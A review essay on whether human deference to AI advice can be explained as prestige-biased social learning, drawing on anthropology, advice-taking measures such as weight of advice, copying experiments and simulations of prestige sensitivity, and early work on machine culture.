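# Human deference to AI as prestige-biased social learning

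## Copying, status and advice: the ideas needed

Prestige-biased social learning is the tendency to learn from people whom others already copy, watch or respect. Anthropologists proposed it to explain how humans pass on skills such as hunting and healing, where a beginner has to choose a teacher without being able to tell who is good. People now put many questions to AI systems, often without being able to tell how good those systems are, so the same psychology may explain some of their deference to AI. Deference means adopting another's judgement or choice in place of one's own because of who gave it. Two competing explanations are that people use AI because it is handy, much as they use a calculator, and that employers and circumstances push them into using it.

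Suppose a trainee at a used-car dealership has to price a ten-year-old van. She guesses £8,000, but the dealership's AI system suggests £11,000 and gives a paragraph of reasons. She can't quickly check which is better. The van may take weeks to sell, and one sale would prove little because a single keen buyer might pay too much. She has noticed that the senior salespeople consult the system all day, and she knows that the manager wants a written explanation from anyone who departs from its figure by more than a tenth. She prices the van at £10,000.

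She may have moved £2,000 towards the system's figure because she thinks it knows more about vans than she does. Or she may have wanted to finish and go to lunch, or picked a price just close enough to the system's to avoid having to explain the difference. Somebody who saw only the price on the windscreen could not tell which. Distinguishing these reasons requires some ideas from research on status, copying and advice.

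### Two routes to status

In most human groups, a few people have more influence than the rest and get more of what they want, usually without a struggle. They can reach that position through prestige or dominance. Prestige is standing that others grant freely because they value a person's skill or knowledge. Young men may carry a great hunter's gear, for example, in the hope of learning from him. Dominance is standing that a person gets through the power to harm others, who give way to avoid it, as they may when they step out of a bully's path.

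Most later work on prestige builds on *The evolution of prestige*, by the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001). A child who had to discover for herself which plants are medicinal would lose years and might poison herself. Copying is faster and safer if she picks the right person to copy, since some people in any group know far more than others. Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection therefore favoured learners who could rank the people around them and copy the most successful.

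Learners need to be close to a skilled person to copy them well. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the theory and its evidence, repeats the original example of a hunter. His success may depend on how he makes his bow, aims and tracks, but also on how he sleeps and on a diet that keeps his eyesight sharp. A learner does not know in advance which of these matters and can see almost none of them from a distance, so he needs to spend time with the hunter, who is free to refuse his company.

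So the learner shows the hunter respect, helps him without being asked, and excuses him from obligations that bind everyone else. He does this in exchange for access, because the knowledge itself is what economists call a non-rival good, meaning that the hunter still has all of it after the learner has picked it up. Both of them gain, and neither has threatened the other. But Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that when many people court the same hunter, each has less chance of a lesson and so can expect less in return for his deference.

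When many learners behave this way, others can see the pattern. A newcomer who has never watched a hunt can notice whose stories people stop to hear and who receives unsolicited help, and can begin by copying that person. She benefits from other people's assessments without having to do the same work herself. Henrich and Gil-White infer from this that learners generally prefer sources who seem popular, a source being anyone a learner copies or consults. The next newcomer can then see whom she pays attention to, so prestige can attract more prestige. The strength of this effect depends on prestige sensitivity, which measures how steeply the chance that people copy a source rises with the prestige it already has. ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026) describes simulations in which natural selection favours learners who follow prestige.

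In this literature, "deference" includes favours, displays of respect, submission to another's wishes and the adoption of someone's judgement. Research on advice studies only the last of these. People can show someone respect without adopting their judgement, as when a junior doctor is courteous to a famous professor but ignores his diagnosis.

Since a learner cannot tell which of the hunter's habits bring success, Henrich and Gil-White expect the learner to copy many of them, including the bow design, the diet and probably the lucky charm. Prestige earned in one field should therefore bring some influence in others, as when people listen to an actor's opinions on politics. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that the 2001 paper is inconsistent on this, treating prestige as specific to a domain in one place and as reaching beyond it in another. They expect prestige to bring influence in other fields,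 but the most influence in the field where the person earned it.

The other feature is that following prestige helps a learner only if prestigious people really are more skilled than others. A shared belief in their skill is not enough, because a group could hold that belief about the wrong hunter and still give him prestige. Following prestige is also worthwhile only where better evidence is hard to get. Big game is scattered and luck plays a large part in any one hunt, so even an honest tally of kills is a poor guide to a hunter's ability. The theory predicts that a learner who could easily see who was good, or easily work out the skill alone, would do that instead. The trainee with the van is much closer to the hunter's apprentice, since her evidence will arrive late and be noisy.

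### Giving way to avoid harm

Dominance requires no knowledge that anyone else wants. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in Humans*, locate its origin in aggression and threats, and they use a standard model from evolutionary biology, the Hawk–Dove game, to explain why any animal would accept a low rank. Two animals meet over some food and each can fight or give way. To put illustrative numbers on it, let the food be worth 10 to either animal and let losing a fight cost 30. An animal whose chance of winning is *p* can expect

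$$10p - 30(1-p)$$

from a fight and 0 from walking off. With even odds the fight is worth −10. It becomes worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 0.75, so an animal does best to yield to any rival it would not beat at least three times in four. If both can judge the likely winner beforehand, from body size or from earlier fights, the stronger one eats and neither bleeds. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the first arrival have the food, can prevent the fight. Repeated across a whole group, such yielding produces a rank order.

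Admiration draws people towards a prestigious person, whom they imitate, while fear keeps them away from a dominant one. Cheng (2020) argues in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* that subordinates tolerate a coercive leader only while the leader can still hurt them and resisting would be worse for them than submitting. Followers of a prestigious person benefit from the relationship, so they have a reason to continue it. If someone stops complying as soon as the threat is gone, they were probably responding to dominance.

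Dominance can work through benefits as well as harm. Zeng and colleagues observe that a dominant person may hand out benefits in order to threaten to withdraw them, as when a boss grants generous bonuses and hints that they could stop. In prestige, the benefit is knowledge, which the giver can share without losing it.

One person can have both prestige and dominance. Skilled people attract followers, and in societies with formal institutions they also rise to posts with power over others' pay and careers. A nurse who carries out the head surgeon's instructions may admire her judgement, fear a bad report from her, or both. Some writers doubt that prestige is ever wholly free of force. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, treats it in *Prestige As Mob-Enforced Dominance* as something that groups impose on their members.

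In the dealership, the manager has a lot of power over the trainee's job and the AI system has none. If the trainee follows the system to avoid a reprimand, she is yielding to the manager's standing, even though the system's number ends up on the windscreen.

### Whom to copy, and how to tell

Learners use several rules to choose what to copy. Suppose a new plot-holder on an allotment (a field of rented garden plots) wants to grow tomatoes. If she has tasted her neighbour's tomatoes and does what he does, she is showing success bias, the tendency to copy sources whose good results one can see directly. In March, when there are no tomatoes to taste, she might notice that everybody takes their questions to the woman on plot nine. If she copies that woman, she is showing prestige bias, the tendency to copy sources whom others copy, attend to or respect. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) warn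 that "prestige" is a technical term here. It refers to receiving more attention or freely given deference from other learners, not to having a grand title or an acknowledged difference in status.

Conformity is a third rule, and researchers easily confuse it with prestige bias because both depend on what other people do. A conformist disproportionately copies the most common behaviour, whoever performs it. Suppose six gardeners in ten sow in April and four in May. Someone who copied a gardener at random would sow in April 60% of the time, and a conformist would do so more often. But a learner with prestige bias will tend to sow in May if a prestigious gardener does.

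Social proof is a related effect in which seeing others do something makes it seem normal or safe. If the trainee sees the salespeople constantly using the AI system, she might infer that it prices vans well, which would raise its prestige. Or she might conclude only that her colleagues won't think less of her for using it, and keep her low opinion of its prices.

Learners need evidence of who is skilled before they can apply any rule that depends on it, and Jiménez and Mesoudi sort the indirect evidence into two kinds. A first-order cue is a feature of the source itself that suggests skill, such as age, confidence, job title or clothes, and one can add a record of past results. On the allotment it might be the neighbour's grey hair and worn gloves. A second-order cue is other people's behaviour towards the source, such as the queue of gardeners at plot nine.

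First-order cues take little effort to read, but their meaning depends on the setting. A suit suggests competence in a bank, but Jiménez and Mesoudi remark that a multicoloured Mohawk does better in the punk scene. Age is a better sign of competence where the world changes slowly than where old skills have lost their value. Some of these cues are also easy to fake. Anyone can sound confident, and people who gain by being copied have good reason to. Second-order cues are harder to fake because they require the cooperation of many other people, and they change as those people change their minds. But they are only as good as the judgements behind them. If the first few gardeners went to plot nine because it is next to the tap, and the rest came because of the queue, then the length of the queue is little evidence that the gardener there is worth copying.

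The trainee has a first-order cue in the system's fluent paragraph of reasons and a second-order cue in her colleagues' habit of consulting it. She doesn't have a series of completed sales to compare with its estimates, which is the evidence she would need to apply success bias.

### Measuring how far people take advice

Psychologists who study advice usually ask a person for an estimate, show her somebody else's, and let her revise. The order matters. Had the trainee seen £11,000 before forming a view of her own, nobody could say whether the figure had changed her mind. The common measure of the change is the weight of advice:

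$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

For the van, the weight is (10,000 − 8,000) / (11,000 − 8,000), or about 0.67, meaning she moved two-thirds of the way to the system's price. It would have been 0 if she had stuck to £8,000 and 1 if she had adopted the system's price. A weight of 0.5 means averaging the two estimates, which is the best policy when they are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

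The ratio is undefined when the first guess equals the advice and can be misleading when the two are close. If her first guess had been exactly £11,000, the denominator would be zero, although she might have thought highly of the system. If she had begun at £10,900 and ended at £11,100, the weight would be 200 / 100, or 2, although her estimate moved by only £200. Moving away from the advice gives a negative number. Researchers commonly trim values to the range from 0 to 1 or drop the problem cases, and either choice can shift an average. A simpler measure for yes-or-no decisions is how often a person switches to the advice after disagreeing with it. If a doctor and an AI system disagree about ten scans and the doctor switches on six of them, she has followed it in 60% of disagreements.

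Neither number shows why the person changed their estimate. The trainee may have read the system's reasons, checked the mileage, and seen that she had overlooked the new engine. In that case, the reasons persuaded her, and she would have accepted them from anyone. Deference is the part of the change that depends on who gave the advice. An experimenter can measure it by showing two groups the same figure and telling one that it came from an AI system and the other that it came from an experienced salesman. If the average weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the difference of 0.2 is the effect of the named source. This difference still doesn't show whether people respect the source or merely find it convenient.

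### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a belief or attitude about a source, and reliance is acting on its advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with behaviour, such as the weight of advice, and the two can differ. A trainee who thinks the system is hopeless may still enter its prices because the manager insists. Another may think it is excellent but never open it because she enjoys pricing vans herself. How much people use a system is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust it, and vice versa.

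Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. Calibrated deference means following a source when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is setting it aside when it is right. Suppose the system prices 100 vans and, once they have sold, 80 of its figures turn out to have been close. A trainee who has heard that it is right four times in five might think it sensible to follow it four times in five. If she cannot tell the good answers from the bad ones, this is what she should expect:

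| | System right (80 vans) | System wrong (20 vans) |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | 64 | 16 (over-reliance) |
| She sets it aside | 16 (under-reliance) | 4 |

Her rate of reliance matches the system's accuracy, but she has still gone wrong 32 times. Following the system on every van would have produced only 20 failures, all of them over-reliance. To have fewer than 20 failures, she has to identify which of the system's answers are wrong, and even then she gains only if her own price is more accurate than the system's.

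Prestige is of limited use for that task. A second-order cue, such as her colleagues' respect for the system, applies to the system as a whole, so at best it can help her estimate the 80% fairly, but not find the other twenty vans. She needs something that varies from one answer to the next to find those, such as her own knowledge of vans, or wording that becomes less confident when the system is more likely to be wrong.

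## Whom people copy: the evidence from human groups

Observing everyday life is a poor way to test whether people follow prestige mainly when they cannot easily see who is skilled, because prestigious people are often skilled too. A trainee who imitates a celebrated surgeon could be responding to the surgeon's fame or results. Most direct tests have therefore used games in which the experimenters control what each player can see about the others.

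### When people look at prestige

For *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) ran an online quiz with 269 players in 30 groups. The 100 questions covered geography, art history, languages and the weights of objects, and players had fifteen seconds to choose between two answers. Instead of answering, a player could press "Ask Someone Else" and take another group member's answer. Points gained this way counted like any others, and a score above 85% earned a $20 bonus.

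Prestige in this game was the number of times that others had copied a player during the first 40 questions. The experimenters did not invent these numbers. They varied only what players saw when they asked for help:

| Groups | First 40 questions | Last 60 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Random ID numbers | A choice of ID numbers or times copied |
| Prestige | Scores so far | A choice of ID numbers or times copied |
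| Success | Scores so far | A choice of first-round scores or times copied |

The number of times a player had been copied gave later players some evidence of that player's skill in the prestige and success groups, where early copiers had seen scores, but not in the control groups, where people had picked among random numbers.

Players in the prestige groups clearly preferred the count to the ID numbers. Brand and colleagues estimated their preference at 3.15, on a scale where 0 means no preference and positive numbers mean a preference for the count. In the success groups, where players could see scores, the estimate was −3.62, which means they preferred the scores. Players who did look at the count then chose the most-copied person on offer about 98% of the time.

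The results from the control groups are less clear. Brand and colleagues had predicted that players would be indifferent between a random ID number and a count based on random ID numbers. The estimate leaned towards the count, at 1.57 (89% interval −0.22 to 3.45), but it is too uncertain to establish a preference or rule one out. So the quiz gives good evidence that people stop relying on prestige when they can see scores, and weaker evidence that they notice when prestige is uninformative.

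Players did not copy much in any group. They asked for help on 13.5% of the later questions in the prestige groups, 15% in the success groups and 9% in the control groups, and 68 of the 225 people who finished never copied at all. Average scores were similar across the three kinds of group, but within the prestige and success groups, people who copied more scored higher. The three best players in the experiment, who each scored more than 90%, all happened to be in control groups, where nobody could see how well they were doing, and their group-mates copied them two, three and five times.

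The same researchers ran a pattern-guessing game in Finland and got similar results. Players used prestige least when they could see scores at no cost. When seeing scores had a cost, they relied on prestige as much as when they had no other information, as one would expect if prestige is an easily obtained substitute for better evidence.

An earlier experiment by Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi had a different result. Its players designed virtual arrowheads and could copy other people's designs. When they could see both a design's score and how long others had spent looking at it, they used the two about equally, although the experimenters had made up the viewing times. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that this may have been habit, since scores appeared only in the last of three rounds, after players had spent two rounds learning to rely on viewing times.

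### How much a lead in prestige is worth

These experiments show that people sometimes look at prestige, but not how much more influence a source gets from having more of it. The answer decides whether a group spreads its attention over many sources or ends up following one. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, studied this with a simulation, an experiment and a second simulation in which the bias itself could evolve. In the first simulation, the weight that an observer *i* gives to a possible source *j* is

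$$w_{i,j} = (1 + P_j)^{s} \times e^{-dD_{i,j}}$$

Here $P_j$ is the prestige of the source, which rises by one each time somebody else copies it and then fades. $D_{i,j}$ is the distance between observer and source, and the distance penalty $d$ sets how quickly influence falls as that distance grows. Distance can be physical, or it can represent anything else that makes one person less likely to learn from another, such as not being related. The exponent $s$ is prestige sensitivity. The chance that an observer copies a source is that source's weight divided by the total weight of all sources. Adding 1 to $P_j$ gives someone whom nobody has copied yet a chance of being copied.

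The exponent $s$ sets how strongly prestige affects whom a newcomer copies. In the allotment example, two gardeners might live equally close to the newcomer but have prestige of 9 and 4, so $1 + P$ is 10 for one and 5 for the other. If $s$ is 0, she ignores prestige and is equally likely to copy either. If $s$ is 1, she is twice as likely to copy the more prestigious gardener. If $s$ is 2.76, the value Morgan and colleagues later measured in people, she is $2^{2.76}$, or about 6.8, times as likely to copy him.

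Distance can offset this. With a penalty of 1.5, each extra unit of distance multiplies a source's weight by $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22. If the better-known gardener is one unit further away than his neighbour, he has about 0.45 times his neighbour's weight at $s = 1$, but still about 1.5 times at $s = 2.76$.

The value of 1 is roughly a tipping point because being copied adds to a person's prestige, which affects whom later learners copy. At $s = 1$, new learners split between the two gardeners at about the existing 2-to-1 ratio, so the leader's relative advantage stays about the same, apart from luck. At $s = 2.76$, new learners favour the leader by nearly 7 to 1, which widens the ratio and leads the next learners to favour the leader even more strongly. Network researchers call this feedback preferential attachment, and Morgan and colleagues note that their formula is equivalent to one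 already used in network theory.

The researchers placed 400 simulated individuals at random on a surface and gave each one a different belief. At every step, each individual either invented a new belief or copied somebody else's, using the formula to choose whom to copy. The researchers then measured how unequally prestige was distributed with the Gini coefficient, which economists often use for incomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one individual has everything.

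With a low distance penalty $d$, influence turned sharply unequal somewhere between a sensitivity of $s = 1$ and $s = 1.5$ (the simulation raised $s$ in steps of 0.5). With no distance penalty, the whole population followed a single individual at $s = 1.5$ and above. A higher penalty reduced the inequality by limiting how far a leader's influence could reach, and it also helped individuals who had many neighbours. Differences in $s$ accounted for 58% of the variation in inequality, and differences in $d$ for 1%.

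Everyone in this simulation is equally skilled, and all beliefs are equally useful. With no distance penalty, whoever comes to lead the whole population does so because a few individuals copied them early and others followed. The simulation therefore shows that steep prestige sensitivity is enough to produce a leader, even when no one is more worth copying than anyone else.

A similar simulation in *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) suggests that the kind of cue matters too. It compared two populations of 100, each with two possible behaviours. In one, ten individuals had fixed high prestige, as they might from a title or a suit. In the other, prestige was the number of times others had copied someone, and it became concentrated in very few individuals. When individuals often changed behaviour at random, no behaviour stayed dominant for long in the population with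 fixed prestige. In the other population, one behaviour usually prevailed, but it could give way abruptly, and sometimes more than 80% of the population switched in a single step. Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference to how unequal prestige was, since a change by one person spreads to nearly everyone if nearly everyone copies that person.

### Measuring prestige sensitivity in people

Morgan and colleagues recruited 800 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and put them into 80 groups of ten. Participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and had to say which colour there was more of. The task was hard because the majority colour always had only 42 dots, and people were right about 65% of the time.

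Participants first did this ten times alone. On each of the next 40 trials, they gave an answer and then had to choose a group member whose answer would replace it. An anonymous table showed them each member's prestige, measured as how often others had copied that member so far, and how many of the member's own recent answers had been right. This accuracy record covered only the last trial in some groups and the last three, five or ten in others. Participants earned money both for their own correct answers and for correct answers they copied.

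A participant can learn very little from one trial about who is good. If one member is right 70% of the time and another 60%, they get the same result on 54% of trials, and the weaker one looks better on 18%. Ten trials are still noisy, but they make it easier to tell.

To separate the pull of prestige from the pull of accuracy, Morgan and colleagues fitted an equation in which the two add up. Leaving out a term for differences between participants, the score of member *i* in a group of *n* is

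$$x_i = \frac{1}{n} + \beta_P\frac{P_i^{s_P}}{\sum_j P_j^{s_P}} + \beta_A\frac{A_i^{s_A}}{\sum_j A_j^{s_A}}$$

and the chance of being the one copied is $x_i$ divided by the sum of everyone's scores. The term $1/n$ stands for picking at random. $A_i$ is the member's recent accuracy, and $\beta_P$ and $\beta_A$ are the total weights that people put on prestige and accuracy, where random choice has a weight of 1. The exponent $s_P$ sets how the influence that comes from prestige divides among the members, and $s_A$ does the same for accuracy.

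Prestige sensitivity came out at 2.76, with a 95% interval from 2.61 to 2.91. This is well above the value at which the simulated groups turned unequal. Sensitivity to accuracy was far higher still, at about 22, so that nearly all the influence that came from accuracy went to whoever had the best recent record, even if the lead was small. The weights depended on how much participants knew:

| Past trials shown | Weight of prestige | Weight of accuracy | Prestige relative to accuracy | Mean Gini of prestige |
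|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (poor) | 24.6 | 7.4 | 3.35 | 0.51 |
| 3 (moderate) | 8.5 | 12.1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 5 (rich) | 14.7 | 35.6 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 10 (very rich) | 12.3 | 30.9 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

People gave prestige more than three times the weight of accuracy when information was poor, but less than half the weight of accuracy when it was very rich. They saw both prestige and accuracy at once, and shifted gradually from one to the other as the information improved, without ever ignoring prestige. In the quiz by Brand and colleagues, by contrast, people had to choose which kind of information to see, and nearly always chose scores if they could.

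Suppose a group has only two candidates, one who has been copied ten times and one who has been copied five times. When information is poor, and the less popular candidate got the last trial right while the popular one got it wrong, the fitted values still give the popular candidate about two chances in three of being chosen. Now suppose the group can see ten trials, and the less popular candidate was right on seven and the popular one on six. That small lead gives the less popular candidate nearly three chances in four. The figure of 6.8 to 1 therefore describes only the effect of prestige on people's choices, and the overall odds can still favor the less popular candidate.

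Influence in the groups was quite unequal. The average Gini coefficient was 0.47, the same as in a group of ten where one member received 57% of the copying and the other nine shared the rest equally. Morgan and colleagues think the coefficient was probably still rising when the 40 trials ended. It was lower than in the simulation, where only distance limited the leader's influence.

With better information, people relied less on prestige, but influence did not become noticeably more equal. Morgan and colleagues suggest that participants shifted their attention from the most-copied member to the most accurate one, and in either case one person can receive most of the copying. The inequality of influence in a group is therefore a poor guide to whether the group is following the right person.

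### Whether prestige found the skilled

Skilled members did have more prestige when participants started with enough information. With very rich information, a member whose accuracy was one standard deviation above the group's average had about 50% more prestige than an average member. With poor information, the difference was only about 8%, and the data are also consistent with no difference. Several people who were bad at the task became popular.

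People relied on prestige most when they had only one trial to go by. Prestige was also least reliable in those groups, because it came from people who had only one trial to go by themselves. Morgan and colleagues argue that it may still have been better than the alternative, since a count that combines many weak judgements can be more accurate than a single weak observation. They expect prestige to be most useful when individuals know too little to pick out the best source themselves but collectively know enough to find it.

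They also asked whether natural selection would produce the sensitivity they had measured. In their second simulation, which ASU News described, 2,000 individuals worked in groups of 20 and did better when they copied more able sources. Individuals inherited their sensitivity to prestige, their sensitivity to accuracy and the balance between the two, but not their ability. After 5,000 generations, prestige sensitivity had settled at around 3 and accuracy sensitivity at around 20, both close to the values in people. The simulation also suggested that both sensitivities should rise slightly as information improves. The researchers had not expected this, but they found the same pattern when they reanalysed the experiment.

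However, the simulated individuals always put more weight on prestige than on accuracy, while people did so only when information was poor. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people have learned to be wary of prestige because in real life it can come from things unrelated to skill. In the simulation, prestige could come only from other individuals' attempts to find the most able. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it.

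The close match between the evolved and measured sensitivities is also weaker evidence for an inherited instinct than it may seem. The simulation searched for a way of choosing that scores well in a particular task. People earning money in a very similar task had reason to find such a way themselves, by reasoning or trial and error, so the match would not be surprising even if nobody had inherited a tendency to follow prestige.

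The experiment has other limits. Participants had to copy somebody on every trial, so the results show whom people copy when they have to, not how willing they are to copy. When Brand and colleagues made copying optional, people mostly answered for themselves. Only 501 of the 800 recruits completed every trial, partly because the software removed anyone who took more than a minute to respond. Another 149 left without completing the final debriefing, and the researchers discarded their data. The participants all came from one American job site, and the researchers did not record their age or sex, so the study can't show whether 2.76 would hold in other countries or differ between kinds of people.

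The game also left out dominance, since group members were anonymous and could neither threaten nor reward each other. In real groups, dominance may matter most at the start. Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, argue that forceful people can gain rank among strangers quickly by talking more and interrupting, while prestige takes time because members have to learn who is competent and whom the others consult. A game without talking or bullying would miss that early phase.

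### One bias or several processes

Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias*, argues that researchers use the term "prestige bias" for things that may have little to do with each other. In the original theory, prestigious people have acknowledged skill, and others respect them and do them favours. In many experiments, however, researchers measure prestige only by how many people look at someone. People can also admire someone without wanting to copy them: Stephen Hawking had great prestige, but hardly anyone outside physics tried to do what he did.

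Chellappoo argues that an experiment that defines prestige as being watched assumes part of the theory it claims to test, like a study that defines depression as low serotonin and then tests whether the two go together. Acerbi and Tehrani used prestige in its everyday sense. They attributed the same quotations to either famous or invented people, and the famous names made no detectable difference to how much readers liked the quotations. Jiménez and Mesoudi reply that prestige should not matter in this task, because anyone can tell whether they like a quotation and nobody gained or lost by their choice.

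The same complaint applies to the dots and the quiz. Players saw a number next to an anonymous row in a table, and could not admire that person, do them favours or spend time with them. The games test whether people choose whom to copy by looking at whom others copy, which is a central part of the theory, but they cannot test whether showing respect gains a learner access to a teacher.

Chellappoo's other objection is that people may copy prestigious sources without having a special bias towards them. A prestige bias could make people attend to such sources automatically. But people could also work out that a much-consulted person probably knows something, in which case ordinary reasoning explains what they do. Chellappoo's example is the food taboos of Fiji, where pregnant women avoid certain fish that may contain toxins. They learn which ones from older relatives and respected "wise women",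 and the anthropologists who studied them took this as a case of prestige bias. But a pregnant woman in Cambridge who gives up soft cheese after asking her mother, her doctor and the health service's website has learned in much the same way, and most people would say that she wanted a healthy baby and asked those who were likely to know.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when following prestige no longer makes sense. If the bias is automatic, people should copy prestigious sources even when prestige is unrelated to skill, or when the actions they copy obviously do not help. In an experiment by McGuigan, five-year-olds copied more pointless steps in opening a box when their head teacher demonstrated them than when a less senior adult did. But the head teacher was also familiar to the children and had authority over them. Chudek and colleagues instead used two unfamiliar adults,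 and showed bystanders watching one and ignoring the other. Children copied the pointless steps of both equally.

An automatic bias could also influence people without their knowledge. Reddit users rated social influence as a minor reason for their votes on other people's posts, but a separate experiment found that adding a fake positive vote made further positive votes more likely. Chellappoo accepts that this kind of evidence would favour a real bias if it were common.

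The quiz doesn't show whether people have a special bias toward prestige. A sensible person without one would also switch from prestige to scores, which Brand and colleagues present as a success for the theory. The control groups could have separated the two explanations, because how often someone had been copied was useless information there, but the estimate for those groups was too uncertain. The arrowhead experiment is better evidence that people follow prestige more than is sensible, because its viewing times were invented. However, the players had no way of knowing this, so relying on the times may still have been reasonable.

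Chellappoo grants that a group can end up sharing the same practices whether its members follow prestige by instinct or by reasoning. The feedback in the formula likewise depends only on how steeply people favour much-copied sources, not on why. The reason matters more for predicting when people will stop. Someone who follows a source because it seems worth following should stop once it no longer does, but an automatic habit may last longer.

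### Prestige and skill outside the laboratory

Jiménez and Mesoudi found that researchers have rarely tested properly whether prestigious people in real communities are more skilled than others. Many field studies measured something other than prestige, or asked people to name who was knowledgeable without checking whether their answers were right.

Some of the better evidence comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Researchers asked them to rank local hunters from photographs, then tested those hunters. Hunters with better reputations shot more accurately, could draw a heavier bow and recognised more animal calls, but their eyesight was no better. This is fairly close to the evidence needed to support the theory, since the researchers measured both reputation and several of the skills behind it.

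Results from the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon are more mixed. One team asked villagers to name important men and explain their choices. Villagers cited a man's formal position for 72% of the nominations and his knowledge for only 2.5%, and men nominated for personal qualities knew no more about medicinal plants than others. But a man can be important because he holds an office, which is not the same as having prestige. Another team asked the Tsimane about respect and found that better hunters were more respected. However, good hunters had no more influence than others over village disputes. That influence came with education and fluent Spanish, presumably because dealing with outsiders had become more useful than hunting. People may therefore continue to respect those who have a skill after it has become less useful.

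In Fiji, villagers regarded as wise women or good teachers also tended to have a reputation for knowledge. The researchers relied on villagers' opinions of who knew most, so the result could mean only that people respect those they believe, rightly or wrongly, to be knowledgeable.

There is even less evidence that people actually copy prestigious individuals. A survey of more than a thousand texts on leadership, covering 60 cultures, found that prestige often went with knowledge and skill, but found little about people preferring to learn from the prestigious. Anthropologists may not have thought to record this preference, or most teaching may happen at home. In the Fijian villages, women learned the food taboos mainly from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law, and just under a quarter mentioned a wise woman. Relatives are easy to reach and have a reason to help, so a learner may do best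 to start with them and turn to a renowned expert later.

Real communities can also limit prestige in ways the simulations leave out. Morgan and colleagues mention the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, who disparage the meat a hunter brings back and may share the credit with whoever made the arrow. Among the Aché of Paraguay, a successful hunter may leave his kill outside the camp for others to find. Such customs could keep influence more evenly spread than a sensitivity of 2.76 would suggest, because they interrupt the feedback before one person gains too much influence.

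In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Brand and Mesoudi (2019) recruited 30 groups of five people who already knew each other, including members of sports clubs, bands and chess clubs, in Cornwall, in south-west England. Members took a general-knowledge quiz alone, then spent ten minutes agreeing on answers together. Next they voted in secret for one member to answer bonus questions for the group, with a £500 prize for the group whose representative did best. Finally, they rated one another's prestige and dominance.

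People voted for those who had scored well individually on the quiz, even though nobody had seen the individual scores. Neither prestige nor dominance predicted who won the vote. As the theory predicts, members whom others had named as people to learn from had more prestige but no more dominance. However, prestige was associated with existing roles, such as captain or organiser, and not with quiz scores.

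Warren (2019), in *Testing an Evo Psych theory outside of the lab*, took these results as a warning against relying on groups of strangers. The results are weaker evidence against the theory than they appear. The groups had just spent ten minutes arguing over the answers, so members had heard for themselves who was knowledgeable, and under the theory, people with direct evidence of skill don't need to rely on prestige. The prestige also came from rowing or chess, and there is a separate dispute about whether it should carry over to a quiz.

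Their direct judgements were not perfect either. Members who had been influential in the discussion were much more likely to win the vote, even allowing for their quiz scores. Women were less likely to win than men, although they had done just as well in the quiz.

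## The prestige account: AI as a source people choose to learn from

On the prestige account, people follow AI systems for much the same reason an apprentice follows a famous hunter. They need an answer they can't easily check, and they think the system knows more than they do, partly because other people seem to think so. The trainee at the dealership fits this account if she moved towards the system's price because the senior salespeople consult it all day, but not if she only wanted to go to lunch.

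### Where the idea comes from

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) propose that people learn culture from chatbots as they do from each other. They define culture as information that people get from others and that can affect their behavior. It changes as people come up with new ideas, pass them on and prefer some to others, and machines now take part in all three. Chatbots such as ChatGPT matter mainly because they pass ideas on. They run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing. Like a library, they therefore hold a good deal of what people know, but they can also answer a question or explain a step again, which makes them more like a teacher.

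Henrich, who co-wrote the original theory of prestige, also co-wrote the article, yet it mentions prestige only in passing, in a list of things people look for in a source, along with competence, success, knowledge and similarity to themselves. The list helps to explain how algorithms select content, since one that ranks popular items first makes roughly the selection its users might have made themselves. The article lists cost, usefulness, harmfulness, personal preference and compliance with regulations as the reasons people choose one AI system over another. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's success to its accessibility and helpfulness, which are good reasons for choosing a tool.

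Brinkmann came closer to the prestige account in Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, telling the reporter that people are more likely to copy someone they see as knowledgeable or important. The reporter then wrote that as more people look to AI as a "cultural authority", they may imitate it more than other sources. Together these remarks contain most of the prestige account, but Brinkmann was describing copying in general, and the reporter applied the idea to AI.

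*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that people had begun to say words that ChatGPT uses especially often. Brinkmann is also an author of that study. In a later version, which covers podcasts up to April 2026, Yakura and colleagues still suggest that AI may become a source people learn from, but they are more doubtful about prestige. They think the usual ways of judging a source, including its past accuracy, prestige and expertise, may matter less with language models. In their view, people pick up the words because the words themselves sound articulate, and hardly anyone in their experiment noticed doing it. An automatic bias towards prestigious sources could also work unnoticed, so the result is compatible with a role for prestige, though it gives no particular reason to assume one.

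Few other researchers make the link explicitly. Lim, Yong and Tan (2025) distinguish dominance from prestige in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, but they use the distinction to describe people's desire for status among other people. Two other papers concern success bias. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models AI use as a habit that spreads when people copy those who do better. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), most learners who could pick a machine as their teacher did so, but they saw only its score and did not know it was a machine. A full prestige account of AI therefore has to take most of its argument from the theory about people.

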